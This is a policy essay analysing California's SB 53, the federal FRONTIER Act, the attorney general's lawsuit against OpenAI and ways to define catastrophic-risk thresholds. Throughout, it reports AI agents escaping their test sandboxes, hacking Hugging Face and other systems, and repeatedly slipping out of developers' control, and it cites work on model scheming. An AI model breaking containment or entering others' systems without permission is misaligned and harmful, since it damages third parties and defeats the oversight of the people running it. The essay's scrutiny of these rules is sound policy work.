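KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The attack would then be reportable if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law gives no number for "materially". Neither Snow's brief answer nor the summary of the law in Davis Wright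 Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions this category.

Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, but the law is also unclear about when that has happened. Suppose a model could have caused $2 billion in damage, but its victims stopped it after $10 million. A developer could say that no catastrophe happened, while a regulator could say that the risk came to pass and did less harm than expected. A report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. A company reporting a doubtful case would therefore have to argue, against its own interest, that its model had caused such an incident.

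### Reporting a loss of control before anyone is hurt

Legislators chose to make harm a condition for reporting some incidents under California's SB 53. An early State Senate summary of the bill listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as reportable. A later analysis from the California Legislature records amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

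The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports developers send to the Commerce Department, and could sue developers that break the reporting rules.

This difference matters most before an attack. Snow told legislators that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in its agents in the weeks before they reached Hugging Face. If the federal rule had been in force and that behaviour had amounted to a loss of control, the government would have received a warning. Under California's rule, a company that repeatedly loses control of a model does not have to report to the state on those grounds until somebody is hurt.

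Defenders of the injury condition can answer that it is much easier to apply, because officials can usually find out whether anyone was hurt. The US House of Representatives text doesn't define "loss of control". Anthropic, for example, says its test environments were connected to the internet by mistake and that its models believed they were still in an exercise, so it could argue that it had lost control of the environment and not of the models.

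The potential penalties make this vagueness serious. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. If a developer failed to report 80 such incidents for 30 days, the maximum federal penalty would be:

80 incidents × 30 days × $1 million = $2.4 billion

However, OpenAI was evidently able to count its losses of control without a casualty threshold. It has also proposed a more precise trigger for SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state in August to cover models still in training. The request defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is open to dispute, but an investigator can check the rest without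 counting casualties or dollars. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable under this definition.

Data breach laws already work much like this. KQED notes that California requires companies to disclose when hackers have breached their data. A company that OpenAI's agents hacked might therefore have to tell the public, even though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

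### Enforcement through older laws

SB 53 had been in force for seven months when Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether his office had received any reports. Snow didn't give a number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies had disclosed the recent incidents voluntarily, and his staff had since briefed developers on their obligations. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Large developers must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Companies submit these reports confidentially, so outsiders can't easily tell how many have arrived.

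California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Neither the state's announcements nor the press accounts of the suit mention a penalty under SB 53.

The first of these laws prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other people's systems. The state also claims a public nuisance, which is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

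Other investigators have also relied on general laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to State AG Report's *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI developers. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the commission's inquiry as the first official US enforcement action concerning rogue AI agents.

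This is evidence against the claim that officials need a countable harm before they can act. So far, though, it is evidence only that they can start a case, because no court has ruled on the allegations against OpenAI. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Defenders of thresholds worry about this, because an official who can sue over anything "unfair" can choose whom to sue.

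The older laws may also have weaker penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for an order to change how the company tests its models, which could matter more than a fine.

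Bonta's office also had to get much of its information from OpenAI. The company let outside researchers investigate the attack, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to study how well the company had responded. The attorney general later subpoenaed more information. A broader reporting duty would have given the state some of this information earlier, whichever law it then used in court.

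### The missing probability

Before a release, somebody has to estimate a risk's probability to decide whether the risk is "material". SB 53 doesn't specify whether materiality depends on the probability alone or on the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of causing an attack that does $900 million in damage. The expected loss is $540 million, but the risk falls outside the definition because the damage would be below $1 billion. A 1% chance of a $5 billion attack has an expected loss of only $50 million, but it may fall inside the definition, depending on what "material" means.

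The table compares two possible meanings. Both cut-offs are invented, since the law has neither, and all three attacks are assumed to follow a listed route.

| Possible attack | Expected loss | Covered if "material" means at least a 1% chance | Covered if "material" means an expected loss of at least $75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $900 million | $540 million | No | No |
| 1% chance of $5 billion | $50 million | Yes | No |
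| 0.1% chance of $100 billion | $100 million | No | Yes |

The answers for the second and third attacks reverse depending on which meaning is used, even though everyone in these examples agrees on the damage and the probability. In practice, people would also disagree about the damage and the probability.

Nobody can forecast damage as exactly as the $900 million example assumes, so the example makes the definition look worse than it is. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of causing an attack, and any attack has a 40% chance of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, which few people would call immaterial. The sharp cut-off at $1 billion therefore matters less in a forecast than after an attack, when investigators know the damage.

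### What companies have promised

A developer could supply the missing probability by stating in its frontier AI framework how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

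The study defines a company's risk tolerance as the most risk it will accept, expressed as both the probability and the severity of harm. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining it. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's policy gives numbers of deaths and dollars for "severe harm", but these measure the severity of an outcome, not the probability at which the company would stop.

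This limits what California can enforce, because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework. If the framework says that the company "may consider" pausing development, the company can keep developing without breaking it. If the framework instead promised a pause whenever outside assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe above one in a thousand, an auditor could check what the assessors had concluded and what the company did next. The SaferAI study says it is "legally unclear" what would count as a violation of a framework. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion don't resolve this, because they only define the danger a company must write about.

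The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and the study acknowledges that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Some companies have since rewritten their frameworks. But the vagueness is avoidable, since a company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### Estimating losses that have never happened

Insurers already estimate losses from unprecedented disasters. A US government programme for terrorism insurance asks them what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

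*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for frontier AI. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they thought of new dangers. The repetition is meant to correct a tendency to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before.

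Their simplest mathematical model adds up the losses from separate events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total. Suppose underwriters expect one AI-enabled cyberattack every 50 years, with an average loss of $3 billion. The expected loss is $60 million a year. If losses follow the exponential distribution that the paper uses as an example, about 72% of attacks would cost more than $1 billion. The expected rate of attacks above the legal threshold is then:

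0.02 × 0.72 = 0.0144 a year, or about one every 70 years

A developer, an auditor and a court could all discuss that figure and ask how the underwriters had reached it, but it would still be a guess. Engineers know a good deal about what explosives do to buildings, while underwriters have no comparable record for attacks by advanced AI. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't eliminate this deep uncertainty, but argue that it can counter both complacency and excessive alarm, since a frightening story may look less likely once its author has to spell out every step.

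The method works best for countable harms. Its simplest model treats catastrophe as a series of separate events, each with a loss, so an underwriter would struggle to say when gradual disempowerment began or how large the loss was.

### How much an imperfect number helps

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that an imperfect number is still more useful to courts and auditors than an open-ended phrase. Safety reviewers have found the same. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside experts had to supply their own definition of severe harm (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident) when they assessed Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models couldn't cause such harm by secretly pursuing its own goals.

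The reply is convincing when a judge reviews an order to halt a model, and after an attack, when people can count the victims. It is much weaker for the duties SB 53 imposes before a release, because these depend on the terms "foreseeable" and "material" and on the company's own promises. Two auditors could agree on what counts as 50 casualties and still disagree about whether a developer had taken the risk seriously.

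A legislature could make those duties more definite by setting a probability as well, for example by requiring developers to treat any estimated yearly chance above one in a thousand as material. Companies would then have a reason to produce estimates just below that level, so the legislature would also have to specify who makes the estimate and let someone independent check it. For incident reports, the rules could describe the events to be reported, such as a model getting into another company's systems without permission. A description like this would be easier to apply than a forecast and would bring in reports sooner than a casualty count.

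Bonta's lawsuit may show how well an open-ended phrase works in court. If the judge finds that testing a dangerous model without adequate containment is a public nuisance, prosecutors will have enforced a safety duty against a frontier developer without relying on a casualty threshold. If the judge dismisses the claim because OpenAI could not have known how much containment the law required, defenders of thresholds will have much better evidence than they do now.
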